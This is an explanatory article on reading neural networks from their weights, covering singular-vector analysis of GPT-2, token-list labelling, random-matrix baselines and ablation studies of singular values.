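# Reading Neural Networks from Their Weights Before Parameter Decomposition: Singular Vectors, the Local Interaction Basis and Bilinear Layers

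## What it means to read a network from its weights

Weight-based interpretability means explaining what a neural network computes by examining the numbers it learned in training, rather than its behaviour on examples. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that a person can follow. Between 2022 and 2024 researchers tried three approaches, which relied on the weights alone to differing degrees. They computed the singular vectors of weight matrices, re-described each layer in a "local interaction basis", and trained networks with bilinear layers, whose weights are easier to analyse than those of ordinary layers. From January 2025 researchers also pursued this aim through parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's parameters into components that add up to the original.

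### Weights and activations

A network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a weight matrix (a table of learned numbers), and adds a vector of learned biases. Many layers then apply a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

A matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (3, 1) into (7, 5), because the first output is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and the second is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Matrices in real networks have hundreds or thousands of rows, but the arithmetic is the same. The vector (7, 5) is an activation, which depends on the input. The numbers in the matrix are weights, and after training the network applies the same weights to every sentence or picture.

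In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, and its activations to the contents of memory during a run. Someone who can read a program's code can work out what it would do on an input nobody has tried, instead of learning only what it did on the runs they watched. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so no one will ever examine them all, but the parameters are a finite, though possibly long, description of the whole function. Olah thinks that considering only realistic inputs does not help enough, because even realistic photographs vary in a great many ways. For example, any object might enter a photograph from any side.

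A successful reading of weights would therefore need no dataset, and it would cover rare cases that a dataset lacks. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) observe in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that activation-based methods, which do need a dataset, dominate the field, above all sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary shows which features (properties of the input that the network represents) are present on a given input, but not how the weights produced them.

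The comparison with source code is imperfect, though, because a network has no variable names. As Olah points out, the line y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and so is a single weight to someone who does not know what its input and output represent. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe this lack of context as a main obstacle to reading hidden layers, along with the number of weights and interactions that often span several matrices. A method that uses only weights has to interpret them through their relation to the network's inputs and outputs, which represent familiar things such as pixels or words.

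### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms that later weight-based work builds on. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total kept at each position in the text. Every later part of the model reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's prediction of the next token.

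Between the two ends are blocks made of two kinds of layer. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one position to another. A head's query and key matrices determine how strongly each position attends to each earlier one, while its value and output matrices separately determine what information it moves. The product of the value and output matrices is the head's OV matrix. If a head attends fully to a token, it multiplies that token's residual-stream vector by the OV matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a head often works with only 64 or 128. Its OV matrix therefore has a low rank, meaning that it acts on few independent directions.

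The other kind of layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. The nonlinearity prevents the two matrices from being combined into one, and ignoring it can hide a real effect. For example, Voss and colleagues describe a neuron in a vision model that detects boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions, whichever side the fine texture is on. When they multiplied the weights through the layers beneath it, the two cases cancelled, so fine texture appeared to have no influence on the neuron, although it has a strong influence in both cases.

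Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the model's behavior if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and it makes little sense to ask what any one of them means. To interpret the stream, we first have to find directions worth interpreting.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons looked like an exception because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, which gives a reason to expect each to represent something. Some do, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether a common look might explain this, they generated images that excite the neuron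 strongly. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation of polysemanticity back to work from 2013 in which single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can examine those connections separately.

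The usual response is to assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons, rather than to a single neuron. Superposition then means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Olah and colleagues introduced the word for a pattern in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that specifically detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the word the meaning used here. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so when one feature is present, several others also appear weakly present. A network can tolerate this interference if each feature is rare, because few are then active at once.

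A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, -1). Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic, but rotating the axes separates the features. If the layer also stores a third feature, no choice of axes can give each feature its own dimension, and this is superposition. A method that returns at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions can find both features in the first case, but it can't return a separate direction for each of the three features in the second.

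### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses any matrix as a sum of terms, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. Each term multiplies the input vector's component along the input direction by the strength, and outputs the result along the output direction. A matrix made of one such term has rank one. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The strengths are never negative and are listed by convention from largest to smallest.

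The matrix from earlier, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has two terms. One has strength 3 and both reads and writes along (1, 1)/√2. The other has strength 1 and reads and writes along (1, -1)/√2. (Dividing by √2 gives each direction a length of one.) Written out as matrices, they are:

- strength 3 along (1, 1)/√2: rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5)
- strength 1 along (1, -1)/√2: rows (0.5, -0.5) and (-0.5, 0.5)

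The two terms add up to the original matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The input (3, 1) has an overlap of (3 + 1)/√2 = 4/√2 with the first direction. Multiplying this by 3 and then by (1, 1)/√2 gives (6, 6). The input's overlap with the second direction is (3 - 1)/√2 = 2/√2, and multiplying this by 1 and then by (1, -1)/√2 gives (1, -1). The two results add up to (7, 5), as before.

Dropping the weaker term would change the output to (6, 6), which is close to the original output. In general, the sum of the strongest k terms of an SVD is the best rank-k approximation to the matrix, meaning the one with the smallest total squared error over the entries. This is why people often look at the top few singular directions first. But the guarantee only covers error in the matrix's entries, and a direction with a small singular value might still matter a great deal to what the network does.

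In this example each term reads and writes along the same direction, because the matrix is symmetric (its rows are the same as its columns) and has positive eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here (1, 1) goes to (3, 3) and (1, -1) stays where it is, so the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the same as the singular values, and the singular vectors are also eigenvectors. If the entries are swapped to give rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues become 3 and -1. The singular values are still 3 and 1, and the SVD puts the minus sign in the second output direction.

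If a matrix is not symmetric, its singular values and vectors can be very different from its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) doubles the second input and writes it into the first output. It has a singular value of 2, but both its eigenvalues are zero. Weight matrices in ordinary networks are rarely symmetric, and many are not even square, in which case they have no eigenvectors, so work on them tends to use the SVD. Eigenvectors are useful again for bilinear layers, where symmetric matrices arise naturally.

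Principal component analysis (PCA) uses nearly the same algebra as the SVD, but decomposes data instead of weights. Given a layer's activations over many inputs, it finds the orthogonal directions along which they vary most. Suppose the inputs to the example matrix vary ten times as much along (1, -1) as along (1, 1). The matrix triples the variation along (1, 1) and leaves the variation along (1, -1) unchanged, so the outputs still vary more than three times as much along (1, -1). PCA on the outputs therefore puts (1, -1) first, while the SVD of the weights puts (1, 1) first. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) argues against relying on singular vectors because the largest directions in a layer's output depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

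### From attention-only models to the three methods

Researchers had read algorithms from weights before 2022. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that the weights connecting simple curve detectors to a more sophisticated one trace the shape of a curve. They used this understanding to set weights by hand, which reproduced much of the detector's behaviour. However, they already knew what the neurons represented, partly from using images.

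Elhage and colleagues came closer to reading a network from its weights alone in their 2021 framework, but they studied drastically simplified transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model of this kind, once the attention pattern is fixed, every path from an input token to an output score is a product of matrices. Multiplying the embedding, a head's OV matrix and the unembedding gives a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. Each entry is the amount by which attending to the first token raises or lowers the score of the second. The rows and columns both correspond to tokens, so the entries need no further interpretation.

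Elhage and colleagues often found an odd type of mistake by looking through the largest entries in the tables. What a head writes depends only on the token it attends to, and the current token affects only how strongly it attends. So if one head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every possible output token has some 2.5 billion entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tries eigenvalues as a summary. A head that copies tokens should map combinations of tokens to higher scores for those same tokens, and so should have positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. The paper notes that this is not proof, because a matrix can have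 only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy. It describes the right matrix decomposition as likely to be highly informative, but does not settle on one.

The larger gap was the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress with them. Sharkey attributes this gap to the MLPs' nonlinearity, which makes it impossible to simply multiply their weight matrices together.

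The three methods from 2022 to 2024 approach these problems differently and use different amounts of data. The singular-vector method, from 2022, applies the SVD to the weight matrices of a trained transformer, including its MLPs, without using any data. The unembedding then links each singular direction to tokens that a person can read. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites the finding that these directions are often interpretable. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes applying the SVD to MLP weights as an alternative to training auxiliary networks.

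The local interaction basis, from 2024, requires a dataset as well as the network's weights, because it is computed from activations and Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a layer changes with each input at one data point.

Instead of applying the usual nonlinearity, bilinear layers multiply two linear maps of the input element by element. Sharkey proposed them for interpretability in 2023, and Pearce and colleagues tested them in 2024. The network has to be trained with these layers, so the method does not apply to most existing models. For small image classifiers, Pearce and colleagues needed only the weights. For language models, they took the input and output features from sparse autoencoders, which learn from activations, and used the weights to work out how those features interact.

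## Singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices

In November 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI-safety company Conjecture published a post about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models. They translated the strongest singular directions of the models' weight matrices into tokens, and in the later layers most of these directions produced lists of related words. The method worked for MLP matrices as well as attention heads, so it seemed to offer a way to interpret MLPs, the part of the transformer on which Elhage and colleagues had made the least progress.

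### Weights as lists of tokens

Two months earlier, Dar, Geva and colleagues' *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) had set out to translate all of a transformer's weights into tokens. Any vector that a layer adds to the residual stream has as many entries as the stream, so one can multiply it by the unembedding, as if it were the model's final state, and get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Other researchers had already done this for the vectors that MLP neurons write. Dar and colleagues extended it to the vectors that neurons read and to the matrices of attention heads, which become tables of token pairs like those Elhage and colleagues read in their small models. They ignored biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies to the stream before each layer reads it.

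Most of Dar and colleagues' examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. In some heads, the highest-scoring token pairs concerned geography or gender, and in others they joined parts of words. For some MLP neurons, the top tokens for the input and output weights were on the same topic, such as months or the media. But Dar and colleagues picked the heads by hand. They drew the neurons at random, but only from the roughly 5% whose input and output lists shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens.

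They also ran the model on 60 film reviews. The tokens for a layer's most active weights matched the tokens for that layer's output better than those for a randomly chosen output, so the lists are somewhat related to what the model represents while it runs.

Millidge and Black tried the accompanying code and called the headline examples cherry-picked. They reported that most neurons gave lists with no clear theme. The 5% figure is consistent with this, but it doesn't measure how many neurons are readable, because a neuron could read one clear topic and write another. Millidge and Black concluded that neurons were the wrong thing to interpret and that directions involving many neurons might be easier to interpret.

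Dar and colleagues split an attention head by its internal coordinates, a method that doesn't depend on neurons. In GPT-2 medium, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and each head works with 64. The value matrix maps 1,024 numbers to 64, and the output matrix maps the 64 back to 1,024. Each of the 64 internal coordinates contributes one rank-one term to the product of these matrices, the OV matrix. However, the coordinates are arbitrary. If we rotate the head's internal space and adjust both matrices to match, all 64 terms change but the OV matrix stays the same. The SVD also splits the OV matrix into at most 64 rank-one terms, but it uses only the product, so the choice of coordinates doesn't affect it.

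### From a matrix to a list of words

We can write each term in the SVD of a matrix M as s·w·rᵀ, where r is the input direction, w the output direction and s the strength. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) compares r to a key that the input either matches or doesn't. Millidge and Black's procedure is then:

1. Take a head's OV matrix, or one of the two MLP matrices in a layer, and compute its SVD.
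2. Keep the singular vectors that live in the residual stream. For the first MLP matrix, which maps the stream's 1,024 dimensions to 4,096 neurons, these are the input directions, and they describe what the MLP reads. For the second MLP matrix they are the output directions, which describe what it writes. An OV matrix has both ends in the stream, and Millidge and Black used the output directions.
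3. Multiply each of these vectors by the unembedding, which gives a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

Each direction gives two lists of tokens, the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. Reversing the signs of r and w together leaves the term unchanged, so the SVD doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive. Both ends matter because the stream can point along r on one input and against it on another, and the head then writes along w in the first case and against it in the second. Millidge and Black therefore read both lists.

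### What the lists contain

Many heads in GPT-2 medium have one broad subject, with a different aspect of it in each direction. In head 10 of layer 22, the second direction concerns writing, the third and fourth recordings, the fifth and sixth journals and newspapers, and the seventh social media, especially Twitter. A head in layer 19 covers law, with directions for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. Other heads are less consistent. Head 2 of layer 22 has some directions for patterns of punctuation and several that Millidge and Black could not interpret.

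Head 3 of layer 22 has no overall subject, but many of its directions are clear. One is for rain and water, another is for dogs and other animals, and another has fire at one end and ice at the other. Millidge and Black thought that opposites might share a direction because the two are seldom needed at once and so would rarely interfere. They suspected that the model's activations contain the same pairs of opposites, but did not check.

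The first singular vector, which has the largest singular value, was usually disappointing. It tended to have the most common words in the language at one end and the rarest tokens at the other. The rare tokens included "GoldMagikarp", which a reader of the post later recognised as one of a group of tokens that almost never appeared in GPT-2's training data.

MLP matrices also gave readable lists, but the lists from one matrix didn't share a subject, as they do in many heads. One matrix might cover politics, online business and a dozen unrelated things, each in its own direction. A head's lists often got worse after about the 30th direction in the ranking, while an MLP matrix's lists could still make sense after the 50th. By about the hundredth, they no longer did. Millidge and Black attribute the difference to rank, since a head has only 64 directions and an MLP matrix has up to 1,024.

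The directions became steadily less readable towards the early layers, and from about layer 5 down most were unreadable. The readable ones often concerned form rather than meaning, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers, or fragments of words. *Traveling Words* (2023) repeats the OV analysis with input directions as well as output directions and reports a similar pattern, with nothing readable in layer 0, one readable head in layer 5, and most heads readable in layer 11.

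This may be due as much to using the unembedding to translate directions into tokens as to the directions themselves. The unembedding is the right way to translate the last layer's output, but an early layer's output passes through many other layers first. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) added directions from a variant of the SVD to the residual stream of a newer model, Gemma-2-2B. They found that a direction's token list predicted its effect on the output well in the final layer, but hardly at all in the first few MLP layers.

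Millidge and Black also had little success with query-key matrices, which determine where a head attends. They suggested that many heads attend by rules that don't depend on topic. For example, a head might attend to whatever token followed the last occurrence of the current token. This rule is the same for every word, so no list of words would describe it.

As a control, they applied the procedure to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. The unembedding therefore does not produce clusters like those in GPT-2 from arbitrary directions.

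### How many directions are readable

Millidge and Black first judged directions by hand. They took the top 40 from the first MLP matrix in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, 960 in all, which took about six hours. A direction passed if roughly 70 to 80% of the tokens in its list fitted one theme. Lists with two clear themes failed, and so did most doubtful ones. The share that passed rose almost steadily with depth. Within a matrix, the first direction usually failed, those in the middle passed most often, and the weaker ones passed less often.

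Going through the top 50 directions of every attention head in GPT-2 medium at that speed would have taken another 100 hours, so Millidge and Black used GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model. One prompt presented each direction's list of words as a question in a verbal aptitude test and asked what most of the words had in common, if anything. GPT-3 tended to propose themes that didn't fit, so a second prompt asked it to check the proposed theme against the list. A direction counted as readable only if it passed both prompts. They covered the first 30 directions of both MLP matrices in every layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large this way.

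GPT-3 labeled about 40 to 50% of directions in the early layers as readable, and 80 to 90% in the later ones. With the layers pooled, the share was about 70 to 80% at every rank from 1 to 30 in all three models. Both sets of labels show readability rising with depth, but only the hand labels show it changing with rank. Millidge and Black call this difference a major inconsistency and do not explain it.

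The prompt may partly explain this. Its first worked example lists very common tokens such as "the", "and" and "of", and gives the answer that most of these words are prepositions. The first singular vector tends to produce a similar list, which the human labellers rejected, so the example may have taught GPT-3 to accept it. The hand labels went down to rank 40 and GPT-3's stopped at 30, which might account for some of the decline among weaker directions.

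Millidge and Black describe the automatic labels as very noisy and probably biased towards finding meaning, a bias that the second prompt only partly corrected. GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt, and one example about fire could make it label everything as fire-related. They also had no correct answers to check the labels against, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own. The post doesn't give the share of lists from random matrices in which GPT-3 found a theme, so we can't tell how far above chance 70 to 80% is.

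*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares the readability of token lists with chance, though for a different small model, Pythia 125M. It measures readability by the average similarity between the tokens in a list, according to a separate model of word meaning. The control is a copy of each weight matrix with its entries shuffled. The table gives the average scores.

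| Vectors translated into tokens | Trained matrix | Shuffled matrix |
|---|---|---|
| OV matrix, output directions | 0.116 | 0.070 |
| OV matrix, input directions | 0.075 | 0.070 |
| First MLP matrix, singular vectors | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| First MLP matrix, single neurons | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| Second MLP matrix, singular vectors | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| Second MLP matrix, single neurons | 0.080 | 0.069 |

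The output directions of attention heads stand well clear of chance, but the singular vectors of MLP matrices barely do, and single neurons score higher than they do in both matrices. This is awkward for Millidge and Black, whose reason for using singular vectors was that neurons were so hard to read. (The same results include figures for query-key matrices that are identical to the OV figures to four decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so they are no help with the question of whether query-key matrices are readable.)

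The scores were also unevenly distributed. Even for the output directions of attention heads, most singular vectors scored no better than those of shuffled matrices, and a minority with very high scores pulled up the average. That is hard to reconcile with the post's figure of 70 to 80%. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Pythia 125M is about as large as GPT-2 small. The similarity score may undercount, because it sometimes misses lists that a person would accept, particularly ones with a grammatical theme. But GPT-3 probably overcounted, and the true share for GPT-2 could be well below the one in the post.

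### Searching and editing with singular vectors

Once directions are associated with words, one can use words to search the weights. Dar and colleagues had averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches" and searched for the MLP neurons closest to the average, finding neurons related to measurement. Millidge and Black did the same with singular vectors. They converted a query into a residual-stream vector, compared it with every direction by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one), and kept the directions with a similarity of at least 0.15. A search for fire returned the fire direction in layer 22, and also directions for ice and rain, whose similarity to the query was strongly negative.

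Converting a direction's top tokens back into a vector only partly recovered the direction. When Millidge and Black used those tokens as the query, the resulting vector had a similarity of only about 0.5 with the original direction, so only a quarter (0.5 squared) of its squared length lay along that direction. They weren't sure why. One likely reason is that a direction gives a score to all 50,000 tokens, while the query used only the top few.

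Editing is simpler. Because the matrix is a sum of terms, we can delete one term by subtraction, replacing M with M − s·w·rᵀ. The other terms keep their directions and strengths, because the directions are at right angles to each other. No training is involved, whereas earlier methods of editing a model's knowledge, such as ROME, need an optimisation process to find the change. (Parameter decomposition also came to use rank-one pieces of weight matrices, but it doesn't get them from an SVD.)

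Millidge and Black removed the fire term from head 3 of layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The probability of "fire" fell much further than when they removed other terms from the same head. It rose when they removed the term they called the ice direction. This is a little puzzling, because if fire and ice were the two ends of one direction, there would be only one term to remove. Perhaps both words have sizeable scores on more than one direction, in which case describing them as opposite ends of one direction is a simplification.

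The edit shows that a particular term affects the words on its list, which the token lists alone cannot show. But the effect was rarely large enough to change the model's overall behavior. Similar processing seemed to happen in many layers, so removing one direction from one head left many others that did much the same thing. A reader asked what would happen if every unreadable direction were removed, or every readable one. The researchers hadn't tried it, but suspected it would do too much damage to the network.

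### When singular values are nearly equal

The most technical objection came from a reader who questioned whether the individual vectors were well defined. Suppose two terms have the same strength, with output directions w₁ and w₂ and input directions r₁ and r₂. If we rotate w₁ and w₂ within the plane they span, and rotate r₁ and r₂ by the same angle within theirs, the two new terms add up to the same matrix as the old ones. The SVD therefore determines the two planes but not the directions within them, and the particular directions a computer returns depend on the algorithm.

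Exact ties almost never occur in a trained matrix, but near-ties cause similar trouble. For example, the matrix with rows (3.01, 0) and (0, 3) has singular vectors along the axes, and changing both zeros to 0.01 turns them by about 32 degrees. The same change to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns its singular vectors by only about 0.3 degrees. A tiny amount of noise in the weights can therefore thoroughly mix the directions of singular vectors whose strengths are close together.

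The objection seemed to apply to GPT-2 because the post included a plot of an OV matrix's singular values, and nearly all of them appeared to be about 10 or about 0. A co-author replied that the plot was misleading. It showed all 1,024 values on a logarithmic scale, but an OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has rank 64, and the drop to about 0 after the 64th value stretched the scale so much that the earlier values looked nearly equal. When he plotted only the first 64, they fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was very close to its neighbours. He agreed that close values make singular vectors unstable, but did not think this explained the results.

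The reply refutes the idea that most of the directions in an OV matrix are interchangeable, but it is less clear that the directions are stable. If the largest singular value was around 10, a steady fall to 0.6 over 64 values makes each one only 4 or 5% smaller than the one before. Whether that gap is wide enough to keep the directions stable depends on how much noise the weights contain. One could test this by perturbing a matrix slightly, or training the model a little longer, and checking whether the same lists appear, but nobody in the exchange reported doing so.

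### The same decomposition in image classifiers

Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) applied the SVD to vision networks in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, three months before the post. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image and records how strongly each one matches at every position. Its weights form a four-dimensional array, which can be turned into a matrix in more than one way. Praggastis and colleagues flattened each filter into a row. The first layer of a small network that classifies handwritten digits has 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so its matrix has 32 rows and 9 columns, and at most nine singular directions.

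The alternative is one huge matrix for the whole image that repeats every filter at every position. For VGG-16, a standard image classifier, each layer's matrix has millions of singular values. Praggastis and colleagues preferred the small matrix partly because a statistic computed from its singular values better predicted how accurate various networks were on test images.

A vision network has no vocabulary to translate the directions into, so they had to use images. For each singular direction, they measured how strongly image patches aligned with it. They then noted which directions responded strongly to at least 75% of the images in a class, and generated synthetic images to show what those directions responded to. They assumed that no two nonzero singular values were equal, which they said held in practice.

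Brown compared the two sets of results in a comment on Millidge and Black's post. In vision networks, too, the top singular direction was harder to interpret than the rest. In VGG-16 it tended to respond to something like fur or hair, which is common to many classes, much as "the" and "of" are common to most texts. He also found that singular directions were sometimes easier to interpret than neurons. He wondered whether the linear residual stream would make the SVD better suited to transformers than to vision models.

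### Whether a readable direction is a unit of computation

A list of related words shows that a direction in the weights lines up with something in the vocabulary, but not that the network uses that direction as a separate piece of its computation. Similar lists can come from places where there is little computation to find. Latent semantic analysis, an old document-search technique, finds directions with clear themes by taking the SVD of a table that counts how often each word occurs in each document. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes an SVD of the unembedding matrix alone, in which each singular vector gathers words from a distinct domain. Millidge and Black also used the unembedding to turn directions into words, so a direction in a head might read well just because it falls near a theme already in the unembedding.

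*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) offers another reason for caution. Its method rotates a single neuron's weight vector until a few tokens score far above the rest. The search includes a penalty for moving too far from the original vector, because otherwise it could settle on arbitrary directions that score just as well. Directions with sharp token lists are therefore easy to find by searching, which makes each individual list less impressive, although it counts in the SVD's favour that it isn't optimised to produce them.

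GPT-2's heads passed Millidge and Black's comparison with random matrices, which shows that the 64 dimensions a head writes to are special, but not that the singular vectors are special within them. The singular vectors of a random Gaussian matrix point in random directions among all 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream, so the comparison doesn't test a head's singular vectors against other directions in its own 64-dimensional space. That test would require drawing random directions from the same space, translating them into tokens, and having someone label both sets without knowing which was which. For an MLP matrix, which can have the full 1,024 directions, one could do the same within the space spanned by its top 30 or so singular vectors.

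The singular vectors might fail this test in a head with a single subject. Suppose one direction lists countries and another lists cities. A rotated direction that mixes the two would list both, and a judge would probably label it "places" and accept it. In head 3 of layer 22, a direction that mixes dogs and rain should be rejected, because the hand-labelling rule excludes lists with two themes. Heads with several unrelated and cleanly separated subjects are therefore much better evidence for the singular vectors than heads devoted to law or literature, although the law and literature heads are more striking examples.

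Millidge and Black did not report a test of this kind, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one since. The shuffled matrices used with Pythia 125M are no substitute, because shuffling destroys the subspace as well as the directions in it. The closest result that Praggastis and colleagues mention is from earlier work on image classifiers, where directions close to the individual neurons were more meaningful than random rotations of them. But that work tested neurons, and a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which is not true of singular vectors.

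For MLPs this difference matters a good deal. In an OV matrix the terms really do act independently once the attention pattern is fixed, because each adds its own contribution to the stream. A term of the first MLP matrix spreads its output over thousands of neurons, and the nonlinearity then acts on each neuron's total from all the terms. What one term contributes to the MLP's output therefore depends on the others, however clear its own list of tokens is. One of the authors conceded a broader version of the point in the discussion under the post: the network might do its real work with directions that combine several singular vectors, and their method could not rule this out. (Nor can an SVD return more directions than the matrix's rank, however many features the model stores.)

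Later researchers have relied less on token lists. *Beyond Components* (2025) and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* test how singular directions affect a model's predictions. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of trained matrices with those of random matrices.

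## Testing which singular directions matter

Millidge and Black read the directions with the largest singular values and judged each by its list of tokens. Apart from a few edits, such as deleting the fire direction, they did not test whether directions with larger singular values matter more, or whether a direction does in the network what its token list suggests. Later researchers compared trained matrices with random ones, removed groups of singular values, and searched for the directions that a model needs for a particular task.

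### The spectrum of a matrix that has learned nothing

Training usually starts from matrices of independent random numbers. Such a matrix has learned nothing, but its singular values still differ, so an SVD will rank its directions all the same. The Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967, predicts how the values spread out. Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no greater than n, and let its entries be independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Nearly all its singular values lie between two bounds:

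- lower bound: ν₋ = σ√n · (1 − √(m/n))
- upper bound: ν₊ = σ√n · (1 + √(m/n))

Between the bounds, the density of singular values at ν is proportional to √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / ν.

Suppose σ is 0.02. For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the shape of GPT-2 medium's MLP matrices, σ√n is 1.28 and √(m/n) is one half, so the singular values run from 0.64 to 1.92. For a square matrix with 1,024 rows, they run from 0 to 1.28, and values near zero are the most common. So in an untrained MLP matrix, the first singular direction is three times as strong as the last, even though neither reflects anything learned.

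In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow use the law as a null hypothesis. They set σ from the entries of each trained matrix and treat singular values outside the predicted range as signs of learning. Agreement with the law is weaker evidence that a matrix has learned nothing than departure from it is evidence of learning, because the law concerns only the singular values. Replacing all the singular vectors of a random matrix with meaningful directions would not change its singular values.

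### Departures at both ends

Staats and colleagues found that the query matrices in Google's BERT, EleutherAI's Pythia-410M and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had singular values well above the predicted range, while those of the attention output matrices stayed close to it. Pythia's value matrix had far more large outliers in block 20 than in block 2. Similarly, Millidge and Black found that readability increased with depth in GPT-2.

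Some matrices also had singular values below the range. In Pythia this happened in both MLP matrices. In Llama, whose MLPs have three matrices, it happened in the two that read the residual stream. (A square matrix cannot show such a departure, because its range starts at zero.)

To check that the outliers reflected something learned, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and found the PCA directions of each layer's input. They then took the largest dot product between each input singular vector of the layer's weight matrix and any of the PCA directions. In BERT's 768-dimensional stream, chance would give a best match of roughly 0.12. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum scored above 0.5, while those inside the range scored much lower. These outliers, which can be found from the weights alone, therefore also aligned with PCA directions of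 the data. However, the measure counts matches with low-variance and high-variance PCA directions equally, so it doesn't show that the inputs vary strongly along these singular vectors.

EleutherAI released copies of Pythia saved throughout its training, so Staats and colleagues could follow the overlap in one block over time. After 1,000 updates, the strongest directions in every type of matrix had begun to match the data. The weakest directions in the MLP matrices gained most of their overlap late in training.

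The attention-output matrices look nearly random by this test, yet the directions that attention heads write had token lists well above chance in Pythia 125M. A head's output directions all lie in the space spanned by its slice of the attention-output matrix, so if that slice were random, the lists should be no better than chance. The two results come from different sizes of Pythia, and a few blocks show some overlap with the data, but the most likely explanation is that training has shaped the directions of the output matrices more than their singular values indicate.

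### Removing singular values

Staats and colleagues then sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size. They set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured how much worse Pythia became at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth always did a lot of damage. For query, key and value matrices, removing groups of smaller values did less damage. For the two MLP matrices, the damage fell and then rose again, so removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a group from the middle.

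This matters for the 2022 results because Millidge and Black labelled only the top-ranked directions. If GPT-2 resembles Pythia in this respect, the last hundred or so directions of an MLP matrix matter more than many of the stronger ones. Those last directions rank far below the point where the lists stopped making sense.

Deleting a very weak term can do harm because the term can still write a sizeable vector if the input along its direction is large, and later layers might amplify a small signal. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Staats and colleagues propose a linear random-matrix model to explain how weak directions can carry more information than stronger ones.

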